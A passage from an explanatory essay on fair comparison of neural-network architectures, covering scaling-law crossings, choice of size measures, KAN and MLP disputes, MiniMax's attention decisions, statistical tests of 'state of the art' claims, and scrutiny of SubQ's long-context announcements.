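A results table like Braid's usually covers one size of each model and one training budget. Other people may use the winning architecture in models a thousand times larger, where its lead can shrink or reverse. In the ASI-ARCH search, for instance, scores at 20 million weights barely predicted how the winners ranked at 340 million.

### Two curves that cross

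A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. For one architecture, trained sensibly at every budget, a common form is

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

where C is the training compute, L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute the team spends, and α and γ describe how large the removable part is and how fast it shrinks. Suppose architecture A follows 2.0 + 1.0 × C^(−0.2) and architecture B follows 1.9 + 1.2 × C^(−0.2), with C in arbitrary units. The losses are equal when 0.1 = 0.2 × C^(−0.2), so C^(−0.2) = 0.5 and C = 2⁵ = 32.

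| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | A by 0.100 |
| 10 | 2.631 | 2.657 | A by 0.026 |
| 32 | 2.500 | 2.500 | Tie |
| 1,024 | 2.250 | 2.200 | B by 0.050 |
| 32,768 | 2.125 | 2.050 | B by 0.075 |

A team that trains both A and B with 1 unit of compute will correctly report that A is better. A company that adopts A on that evidence and trains it with 1,024 units will reach a loss of 2.25, and would need about 3,100 units to match B's loss at 1,024. Running more seeds with 1 unit would make the team more confident in its result, but wouldn't show which architecture is better at the company's budget.

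Training at a second budget helps a great deal. A's lead falls from 0.100 at 1 unit to 0.026 at 10 units, a warning that the ranking may reverse at larger budgets even though A is still ahead. It is hard to tell which architecture is better near the crossing, because the gap is below 0.01 from about 20 to 54 units, roughly the difference that a change of seed makes in a small language model.

Built-in assumptions, which help most when data are scarce, are one reason for such crossings.

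### Ten architectures at several sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. Each model trained for the same number of steps on the same web text, then trained further on language-understanding and question-answering tasks. The table gives SuperGLUE scores for three architectures. The GLU transformer has a gated version of the layer that follows attention.

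| Size (weights in the ordinary transformer) | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Small (60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Base (223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Large (738 million) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The Evolved Transformer scores higher than the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes and lower at the other three. Its lead at the small sizes is weak evidence, since it is under one point and the small Evolved Transformer has about a third more weights than the ordinary one. On the question-answering test, it scored lower at every size. The evidence that it falls behind at larger sizes is much clearer.

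The GLU transformer leads at four of the five sizes but trails by 4 points at Large. Two smooth curves are unlikely to cross twice, so a poor training run at Large is the more likely explanation. A team that tested only at that size would have dropped GLU, even though its close relative SwiGLU was among the few changes that helped in the shared-code experiments of Narang and colleagues.

Some architectures improved little or got worse as they grew. The pretraining score of Performer, which replaces attention with a cheaper approximation, improved by 2.7% between the Base and Large sizes, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, fell from 73.7 to 62.9 on the GLUE benchmark as its size increased. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's results and found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest as FLOPs increased,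 although it wasn't the best at every size. They call architectures that drastically change attention a high-risk choice for an expensive run.

These results come from models that all trained for the same number of steps, so the larger models saw no more text than the small ones. The larger models might have gained more if their training data had grown too.

### What "the same size" means

To compare architectures at equal size, a team has to choose a measure of size. The usual ones are the number of weights (often called parameters), FLOPs, memory and running time. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that these measures can rank the same models differently.

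One example is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation, but almost the same number of weights.

| Patch width in pixels | Tokens | Weights (millions) | Billions of FLOPs | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
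| 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The model with the most weights is the fastest, and the one with the fewest needs 84 times as many FLOPs.

The choice of model size or compute budget can also decide which model wins a comparison, as three models from Tay and colleagues show. The Switch Transformer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only one of them, so it has far more weights than it uses for any one token.

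| Model | Weights | FLOPs relative to the first row | Training steps per second | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, Base | 223 million | 1.0 | 9.3 | 83.8 |
| Switch Transformer, Base | 2.0 billion | 1.1 | 8.4 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary transformer, Large | 738 million | 3.0 | 3.6 | 86.4 |

At roughly equal FLOPs, the Switch Transformer scores slightly higher than the ordinary transformer. But the ordinary transformer does far better for its number of weights, as its Large version scores 2.2 points more with about a third of the weights. Which comparison matters more depends on whether an engineer is limited by storage or by the cost of computing time.

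FLOPs are a poor substitute for running time because they don't account for how much of the work a processor can do in parallel, or how long it waits for data from memory. EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that came from a search for low FLOPs, look best when accuracy is plotted against the number of weights or FLOPs, but Swin Transformers do better when it is plotted against running speed. Running time also depends on the processor and the quality of the code, so it isn't a property of the architecture alone.

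Memory needs to be considered separately for training and use. A network that reuses one set of weights in every layer takes little space once trained. During training, though, every layer's intermediate results have to be kept to compute the updates, so most of the saving disappears.

Matching models on one measure can put the baseline at a disadvantage on another. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison at equal compute between a new model with 425 million weights and 40 layers and a BERT baseline shrunk to 20 million weights and 6 layers. The new model saved compute by shortening its input, which did not require removing weights, whereas BERT could only save compute by becoming smaller. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting results against every available measure, and they consider the number of weights the most misleading one to use alone.

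### KANs and ordinary networks

The dispute over Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) is largely about the choice of model size and compute budget. An ordinary fully connected network (MLP) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A KAN instead has a learnable curve on every connection. The curve is a spline made of G polynomial pieces of degree K.

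Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, worked out what this costs. Leaving out small terms, each connection needs

| | Weights | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | 2 |
| KAN | G + K + 3 | 9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3 |

With G = 5 and K = 3, a KAN connection has 11 weights and takes 262 FLOPs, or about 24 FLOPs per weight. An MLP takes 2 FLOPs per weight, so a KAN with the same number of weights does about twelve times as much computation.

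Yu and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on several types of task. On eight formula-fitting tasks, the KAN won seven at equal numbers of weights. At equal FLOPs, it won two, lost one, and roughly tied the other five. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the KAN seemed better at equal weights and the MLP at equal FLOPs. The measure mattered less elsewhere, with the MLP winning on all eight image datasets and on six of eight general machine-learning datasets.

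An ablation by Yu and colleagues traced the KAN's advantage on formulas to its spline activation functions. An MLP with spline activations in place of its fixed ones matched or beat the KAN on every formula task. They recorded the best test score each network reached during training and kept the best configurations, so the winner's curse inflates the scores of both. The searches covered different ranges, with hidden layers of up to 1,024 units for the MLP and 16 for the KAN on most tasks.

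Newer comparisons still disagree. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 structured datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, but the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. The researchers reached a different conclusion when they compared small models with similar numbers of weights.

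*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) compares KANs and MLPs on finding the lowest-energy shape of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. Once the researchers gave the MLP a GELU activation and its best learning rate, the gap fell below 0.0001, and the leader depended on whether they measured the budget in epochs or seconds. They also found that speed gaps between the two depend at least as much on the code as on the architecture. They still recommend KANs as the safer default for this problem, partly because KANs are more accurate per weight in networks of about 400 to 10,000 weights.

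### Convolutional networks with a transformer's budget

By 2023, many researchers believed that convolutional networks do well on small and medium datasets but fall behind vision transformers when both train on billions of images. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, found little evidence for this. Many studies had compared transformers with the original ResNet, a weak baseline, and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute than any convolutional network.

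Smith and colleagues trained increasingly large versions of NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. The budgets ran from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They left the design otherwise unchanged and tuned simple settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. As compute increased, the loss fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes. After further training on ImageNet, the largest version matched published transformers with similar budgets.

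| Model | Type | Pretraining, thousands of TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

An accuracy near 90% on ImageNet's 50,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so the table shows a tie. It can't show which design would do better with ten times the compute, because scores this high leave little room for models to differ.

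The comparison also favours NFNet. Some of the researchers had designed NFNet, and the team copied the transformers' accuracies from other papers, whose models were trained on a slightly different dataset. They estimated the transformers' training times by running the original code on TPU-v4, the chip NFNet was optimized for, and they say NFNet does less well on other hardware. These limits matter less for their actual conclusion, that there is no strong evidence that transformers beat convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

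### Fitting a curve for each architecture

Researchers can fit a scaling law to each architecture and compare the curves, instead of comparing two models. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice in industry. Their platform, released in November 2026, is meant to make this method available to everyone. Contributors propose an architecture, compare it with a supplied baseline, and publish the code, logs and failed trials for others to review.

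The first phase uses five compute budgets of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A budget C is the product of M, the training FLOPs per token, and D, the number of tokens. M grows with model size, so the same budget can train a large model on a little text or a small one on a lot. Each architecture should be compared at its own best balance of model size and text, and the platform offers three levels of effort for finding it.

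| Setting | What the team tunes for the new architecture | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it reuses the baseline's best size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size | 5 |
| 2 | Model size and amount of data, with four to six sizes per budget | 20 to 30 |
| 3 | Also the learning rate and batch size, for example 16 combinations for each size | 320 to 480 |

Wang and colleagues suggest the first setting for small changes, where the baseline's hyperparameters should still fit. For larger changes, it puts the new architecture at a disadvantage, whereas unequal tuning usually favors the new architecture.

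For the two more thorough settings, the fitted law for the lowest loss is

L(M, D) = L∞ + (a × M^(−p) + b × D^(−q))^r

The first term in the bracket shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The exponent r lets the two interact. With r = 1 they would add independently, as in the earlier Chinchilla law, which fitted these results less well. A further term adds the loss from using a suboptimal learning rate or batch size.

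#### How accurate the predictions are

Wang and colleagues fitted the law to two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Both use full attention in every fourth layer. In the other layers, which take less compute, Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and OLMo3 uses sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the tokens shortly before it. The average error on the runs used for fitting was 0.25% for Qwen3.5 and 0.27% for OLMo3. It was 0.32% on four larger runs, with compute budgets up to about ten times the largest used for fitting.

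Errors this small are impressive, but the gaps between architectures are small too. The paper doesn't rank its baselines, but OLMo3 has the higher loss in every row of its published results.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Qwen3.5, best measured loss | OLMo3, best measured loss | Measured gap | Gap between the fitted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.474 | 3.517 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.255 | 3.298 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
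| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.035 | 3.084 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.877 | 2.908 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.713 | 2.747 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 1 × 10²¹ | | | | 0.002 |

The fitted curves almost meet at 10²¹ FLOPs, but the larger runs suggest that the actual losses are not about to cross. At 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, Qwen3.5 did 0.31% better than its scaling law predicted, and at 9.8 × 10²⁰, OLMo3 did 0.49% worse. If similar errors apply at 10²¹, the true gap in loss is about 0.02, ten times the predicted one. A scaling law can predict each loss to within half a percent and still be too inaccurate to tell which of two similar architectures will lead at the next size.

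#### Longer training and the final decay

The second phase trains models with about 1 billion weights on roughly 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion in much longer passages. This tests whether a gain survives longer training and appears in benchmark scores as well as the loss. The runs use over 130 tokens per weight, about ten times as many as the longest first-phase runs at that size. The Qwen3.5 law overestimated the loss in all 11 pretraining runs, by about 1% on average.

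Those 11 runs differ only in learning rate and batch size, and their order changed near the end. The training schedule holds the learning rate at a peak and lowers it over the final 20% of the steps. Just before this decay, the run with a peak of 0.0008 and a batch of 4 million tokens had the lowest loss, and the run with a peak of 0.003 and the same batch was eighth. After the decay, the 0.003 run was first and the 0.0008 run was last. Some of the improvement from training at high learning rates appeared only once the rate came down. All 11 runs share one architecture, but different architectures often suit different learning rates, so a team that compares two of them before the decay could easily pick the wrong one.

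The search for a good recipe across both stages took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs, eleven times the 1.47 × 10²¹ needed for a single run with the chosen settings. To save that compute, Wang and colleagues reused the Qwen3.5 recipe for OLMo3 without tuning it. OLMo3's loss after pretraining was 2.537, against 2.488 for Qwen3.5. Changing the recipe moved Qwen3.5's loss by up to 0.024, so a recipe tuned for OLMo3 might close a good part of that gap. If a tuned model beats the second-phase OLMo3 baseline, its lead may also come partly from tuning.

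### MiniMax changes its mind twice

Companies that train the largest models seldom publish the architectures they rejected. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is an exception. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. Sun, who led pretraining for its successor, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrid models had looked as good as full attention on commonly used benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the model until the gap seemed to close, but couldn't know whether those tests would remain informative at even larger sizes.

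MiniMax went back to full attention for MiniMax-M2, which has 230 billion weights. It also tried sliding-window attention in some of the model's layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores from the end of pretraining.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
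| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A paper with only the first three rows would have reported that the hybrid saved compute with no loss in performance. After further training, the hybrid did about as well as full attention on many shorter tasks and better on some, but much worse on long ones.

MiniMax switched its models to sliding windows partway through pretraining, and Sun writes that many long-range attention patterns form early and hardly change afterwards. A model trained with sliding windows from the first step might have learned different patterns, so the result may not apply to it. Xiaomi kept such a hybrid for its own model. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), it matched or beat full attention once each token was able to attend to almost nothing. Sun says that this mechanism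 did not cause MiniMax's problem.

*Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose team builds hybrid models, describes how people online concluded within days of MiniMax's decision that efficient attention was dead. MiniMax (2025) had said that it was still working on the problem.

By June 2026 MiniMax had changed course again. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe a design where each token scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and attends to only 16 of them. The chosen blocks can lie anywhere in the earlier text, unlike the tokens in a sliding window. They trained a model with 109 billion weights from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and it performed on a par with a full-attention model. The company then used the design in MiniMax-M3. At a length of 1 million tokens, the new attention needs 28.4 times fewer FLOPs per token, but it reads a prompt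 only 14.2 times faster and writes an answer only 7.6 times faster. Even with custom code, the FLOP count therefore overstates the speed-up by a factor of two to four.

Large laboratories also rely on small tests. M2 splits its experts into many small ones, and the published ablation for that choice used models with 17.8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. M2 itself is 13 times larger and trained on 58 times as much text. The ablation may well be right, but it covers only one model size and one compute budget, and the company behind M2 had already been misled by a result of that kind.

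### Whether small laboratories can afford several sizes

Few university groups can train a model with 109 billion weights, so requiring it would leave architecture research to a handful of companies. Tay and colleagues say they don't expect researchers to report every scale. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about limited compute. In their survey of 2,919 papers on language-model architectures, about a third had no industry involvement, and those papers received less than 10% of the citations.

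Smaller models take much less compute to train. In ArchSpace, one run at each of the four lower budgets takes 44 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total, which adds 44% to the compute for the single run at 10²⁰ and brings the total to 1.44 × 10²⁰. A modern data-centre GPU, which can realistically sustain 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, would finish all five runs in five and a half days. The same GPU would need 57 days for a single second-phase run and 20 months for the full recipe search. A small group can therefore train models at several budgets, even if it can't tune thoroughly at each one.

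The choice of score matters at small sizes. After the main part of pretraining, the 1-billion-weight ArchSpace models got 23 to 28% on the multiple-choice MMLU questions, where guessing earns 25%. When two architectures both score at chance, benchmark accuracy can't separate them, but the loss can. The loss wouldn't have revealed MiniMax's problem with multi-step reasoning, though, and neither would testing a small model that couldn't do such problems anyway. A research group that can train only small models can't rule out such failures and has to limit its claims accordingly.

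The Braid team could train its network and the older one with 6, 25 and 100 million weights, at matched FLOPs, and report the gap at each size. If Braid's lead shrinks from 1.5 points at the smallest size to 0.8 and then 0.2, it is a good choice for a phone but a doubtful one for a model with a billion weights.

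## From an average score to a claim of general superiority

A team that has compared Braid with its rivals on several datasets and at several sizes has dozens of scores to summarize in one sentence of an abstract. Usually the team averages them, puts the highest average in bold, and calls its architecture "state of the art" or "superior". The bold type looks the same whether the lead is 0.1 points or 10, and whether it comes from every dataset or only one.

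### A lead that comes from one dataset

Suppose architectures A and B have these accuracies on five datasets.

| Dataset | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 2 | 89 | 90 | −1 |
| 3 | 79 | 80 | −1 |
| 4 | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| 5 | 84 | 85 | −1 |
| Mean | **83.2** | 82.0 | +1.2 |

A gets the bold type, although B is better on 80% of the datasets. Without dataset 1, B leads by a full point.

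Which model leads also depends on how the team averages the results. A makes 25% fewer errors than B on dataset 1 and 10%, 5%, 20% and 7% more on the other four. If the team averages these percentages, B leads by about 3%.

The plain average is still useful to someone who expects equal numbers of images of all five kinds, who will get six more correct labels per 500 images from A than from B. Someone whose images resemble dataset 2 will get one fewer correct label per hundred by switching from B to A. "A has the highest mean accuracy on these five datasets" is accurate for both people, while "A outperforms B" misleads the second.

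Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, the share of matching abstracts ranged from 19.7% at ACL, a language-processing conference, to 41.2% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Across all six it was 29%, down from 33% in 2021. The search can't distinguish papers that claim state-of-the-art results from papers that only mention state-of-the-art rivals, and it misses claims worded differently, such as "best performance".

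### Effect size, win rate and breakdown point

Oh argues that readers who see "state of the art" expect more than the best average. They also expect the lead to be fairly large, to appear on most tasks, and to survive small changes to the benchmark. Oh tests each expectation with a standard statistic. If δ is A's score minus B's on one dataset, and k is the number of datasets, then

effect size = (mean of δ) / (standard deviation of δ)

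win rate = (number of datasets with δ > 0) / k

breakdown point = (smallest number of datasets whose removal ends A's lead) / k

The model with the better average passes if its effect size is above 0.2, its win rate above 60% and its breakdown point above 0.2. An effect size of 0.2 means that the lead is a fifth of the typical variation between datasets. (Oh describes it as slightly larger than that variation, which is a slip.)

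In the example, δ has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so the effect size is 0.24 and A passes the first test. A's win rate of 20% clearly fails. The breakdown point is exactly 0.2 (one dataset in five), which also fails.

Oh applied the tests to public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or among all 14 for forecasting. The ten benchmarks come from seven sources because Oh split TabArena by type of task and TSFM-Bench, a forecasting benchmark, by error measure. The last column gives the share of pairs that differ significantly under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between two models by size, ignoring which model won, and checks whether one model's wins account for an unusually large share of the high ranks.

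| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one test | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, predicting numbers | 13 | 58% | 38% |
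| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 75% | 65% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% failed at least one test. Failures were most common near the top of the rankings, where state-of-the-art claims are also concentrated. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models failed, compared with 20% of pairs among the top sixty.

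Oh's result for TabArena's regression tasks probably reflects the averaging more than the models. Oh averaged raw errors across 13 datasets. These errors are in each dataset's own units, so a dataset of house prices can outweigh one of temperatures. If one dataset supplies nearly the whole difference between two models, the effect size is always close to 1/√13, or 0.28. Oh reports an average effect size of 0.28 for this benchmark, with very little variation between pairs of models. TabArena's own leaderboard avoids the problem by using Elo ratings.

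### Weak evidence or varied tasks

Oh concedes that the tests can't distinguish weak evidence of a lead from performance that varies across tasks. A model may have a low win rate because its lead is due to chance, or because it is much better at some tasks and slightly worse at the rest.

The last two columns of the table help separate the two. On the forecasting benchmark with squared error, at least 39% of pairs both failed one of Oh's tests and differed significantly. Chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain those differences, so the failures mostly reflect uneven performance. In some pairs, the significant difference may even favour the model with the worse average. The 65% is probably too high, though, because the 72 tasks are 18 datasets with four forecast lengths each, and results for the same dataset tend to be correlated.

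In speech recognition, by contrast, at least 45% of pairs passed all three tests even though the difference was not significant. With only eight datasets, a model that is no better than its rival will win five or more of them 36% of the time. Passing the tests on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence of superiority, and a lead that fails them on a large benchmark isn't necessarily due to chance.

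A team can settle much of this by reporting the standard error of the average lead, which is the standard deviation of δ divided by √k. For A and B it is 4.9/√5 = 2.2 points, nearly twice the lead, so another draw of five datasets could easily put B ahead. Repeated training runs help show whether A is better on a particular dataset. If A beats B by about 10 points on dataset 1 with every seed, A suits that dataset, but it is still uncertain how common such data are.

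#### More tasks

Oh concludes that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't make its rankings more stable, because tasks in one benchmark share data sources and design choices and so provide little independent evidence. When Oh sampled subsets of HELM MMLU's 57 subjects, the share of pairs that failed at least one test was 30% with 7 subjects, 41% with 27 and 39% with all 57.

A simpler explanation for the numbers is that none of the three statistics measures how certain the lead is. As a benchmark grows, each one settles near a fixed value, just as the share of heads settles near 50% over many coin tosses. If A truly wins on 55% of tasks, it will fail the win-rate test on a benchmark of 10,000 tasks, however certain its lead is.

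The effect-size test is also more likely to mistake a tie for a real lead when a benchmark has few tasks. Suppose two models are equally good and their differences vary independently and normally from task to task. One will lead by luck, and its effect size will be 0.2 or less, which fails the test, only 38% of the time with 7 tasks but 86% of the time with 57. This fits Oh's data, where failures rose from 9% of pairs with 7 subjects to 23% with 57. Adding tasks therefore helps readers judge whether a lead is real, though it can't make an uneven model consistent.

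#### Whether the thresholds are too strict

Oh's 60% threshold is a share of tasks, while the 75% that Bouthillier and colleagues ask for is a share of pairs of training runs on one task, so comparing the two doesn't support Oh's claim that the thresholds are lenient. Oh's better argument is that lowering the win-rate threshold to 50% barely changes the results, with failure rates between 35% and 75%. Four of the ten benchmarks have failure rates below 50% even under the standard settings, although Oh writes that the rates stay above 50% on every benchmark under the most lenient ones.

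The breakdown point is the strictest test. If differences between two models are normally distributed, the three thresholds correspond to effect sizes of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. An architecture with a real effect size of 0.3 would win about 62% of tasks and still count as fragile.

Others object that engineers only want to know which model is best on average. Oh agrees that averages help people find good models but denies that they justify a claim of superiority, and the example of A and B supports that view. A third objection is that experienced researchers already know all this. Oh partly agrees, but points out that this knowledge has done little to change how people write.

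### SubQ and the 12-million-token context

The same problem occurs in company announcements. In May 2026 the company Subquadratic launched SubQ, a language model with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few of the others. *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) presents it as the first language model with a fully subquadratic architecture, meaning that its compute grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. According to the announcement, the model improves accuracy, speed and cost together. The announcement also reports a "research result" at 12 million tokens, where attention needs almost 1,000 times less compute than in other leading models. The model that customers could apply to use was SubQ 1M-Preview.

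Subquadratic commissioned tests from Appen, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) covered the May model, and *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) covered its successor in June. The table combines the two reports.

| Text length in tokens | Speed and compute | Finding facts in the text |
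|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | Measured | 95.6% on average over 13 tasks (May model) |
| 1 million | Measured | 86.2% with eight facts (May model); 100% with one fact (June model) |
| 2 million | No result | 100% with one fact |
| 6 million | No result | 98% with one fact, smaller "nano" variant |
| 12 million | No result | 98% with one fact, smaller "nano" variant |

The evidence on speed is good up to 1 million tokens. When the text became eight times longer, standard attention took 67 times as long and SubQ's attention took 8 times as long, as the company had promised. At 1 million tokens, SubQ's attention took 0.38 seconds and standard attention took 21.4 seconds, a 56-fold difference. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) makes clear that this figure is for a single attention layer, so it isn't the speed-up of a whole model.

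Appen did test 12 million tokens, but only on one task, returning a single fact hidden in a long text. The model succeeded 49 times out of 50, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The task is also among the easiest tests of long context. At 128,000 tokens, the May model scored 100% on it, but only 68% on a harder version with eight keys. An average of 95.6% over 13 tasks hides that weakness, much as A's average hid four losses.

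Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues call the longest runs "exploratory evaluations" in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, but the company presents them in its list of key features as near-perfect retrieval up to 12 million tokens. The "nearly 1,000x" saving in compute is also overstated. The model attends to 0.13% of token pairs, or about one in 770, and multiplying the 64.5-fold saving at 1 million tokens by 12 gives almost the same number.

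The architecture's contribution to accuracy is harder to determine. Subquadratic started from an existing open-weight model, replaced its attention, and trained it on roughly a trillion more tokens of long documents. The company says this training was the most effective way it found to improve retrieval. Comparing SubQ with models from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore can't isolate the effect of sparse attention. As in an ablation, that would require a matched control.

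#### Later results

Subquadratic released its next model, Savant, on December 2, 2026, with a context of 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, asked chief executive Alex Whedon why it didn't start at 12 million, and Whedon said he wanted customers to get used to a very large context first. Dotson also recalls the May launch as offering a model with a 12-million-token context, so the words "research result" had disappeared within seven months.

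The evidence for Savant is broader in that Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% at 4 million tokens on all 13 of the retrieval tasks, a far more informative test than finding one fact. The company ran this test itself and lists no rival's score at that length. On the four benchmarks where it reports scores for both Savant and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, Savant scores 2.3 points higher on one and 3.2, 4.6 and 12.6 points lower on the others. The announcement describes Savant as approaching the Sonnet class, which fits those numbers.

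Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) puts another of the company's models in first place, "marginally ahead" of two rivals with 76. Snap's score on one component of the index rose because it attempted 22% of the questions instead of 50%, even though its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. Declining to guess may be the right behaviour, and the index is meant to reward it, but someone who sees only the first place could easily mistake the gain for better knowledge.

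### Critical-difference diagrams

Statisticians have had tools for comparing models over many datasets for a long time. In 2006 Janez Demšar documented that machine-learning researchers routinely misapplied significance tests or left them out, and recommended a procedure that ranks the models on each dataset. The Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would produce. If they do, a second test, named after Peter Nemenyi, treats two models as different only if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

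CD = q × √(m(m + 1) / (6N))

Here m is the number of models, N is the number of datasets, and q is a constant that grows with m. At the 5% level, q is 2.34 for three models and 3.16 for ten. A critical-difference diagram places the models along a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those too close to separate.

On the six invented datasets from the discussion of dataset choice, the older rival has an average rank of 1.83, the plain network 2.00 and Braid 2.17. The critical difference is 2.34 × √(12/36) = 1.35, so one bar joins all three in the critical difference diagram, which would make it hard to claim a winner.

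Few results tables cover enough datasets to pass such a test. With ten models, detecting a difference of one place in average rank takes about 184 datasets, but papers that use benchmarks test on about four.

The method also has weaknesses. Ranks ignore the size of a win, so A's 10-point lead on dataset 1 counts the same as a lead of 0.1. The order can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. If B beats A on three datasets out of five, B has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. If the comparison then gains two models that come last on those three datasets but finish between A and B on the other two, A still averages 1.6 while B worsens to 2.2. A now ranks ahead of B, even though neither added model beats A on any dataset.

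### Checklists

Conferences try to restrain claims by asking authors questions. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The guidance said that claims should also reflect how far the results are likely to carry over to other settings. Another item asked authors to report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance, and to state which sources of variation the error bars capture. Authors could answer "No" if they gave a reason, as *ML-AutoResearch* did about its error bars.

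These questions address the right problem, but it is easy to answer "Yes" to the one on scope, and neither covers how a comparison is designed, as Dhar and colleagues found. The other reporting standards in machine learning have a similar gap. According to Oh, they put more weight on whether others can replicate a result than on whether the comparison was valid.

There is little evidence on compliance. Some fields have improved their reporting of standard deviations, but most papers that introduce language-model benchmarks still leave out uncertainty. Nobody seems to have compared authors' checklist answers about scope with the claims in their abstracts. The closest evidence is Oh's count of the phrase "state of the art", which appeared in 25.0% of NeurIPS abstracts in 2021, when the conference introduced its checklist, and in 27.7% in 2025. Many of those mentions are harmless, so the figures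 suggest only that the checklist hasn't made the phrase rarer.

Oh uses medicine as a model for improvement. The CONSORT checklist requires authors to disclose how they ran a clinical trial. GRADE, a framework for medical guidelines, rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A conference could adopt this separation without requiring extra compute, so that a paper might recommend trying Braid while describing the evidence that it beats its rivals as weak.

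### Why a single winner still pays

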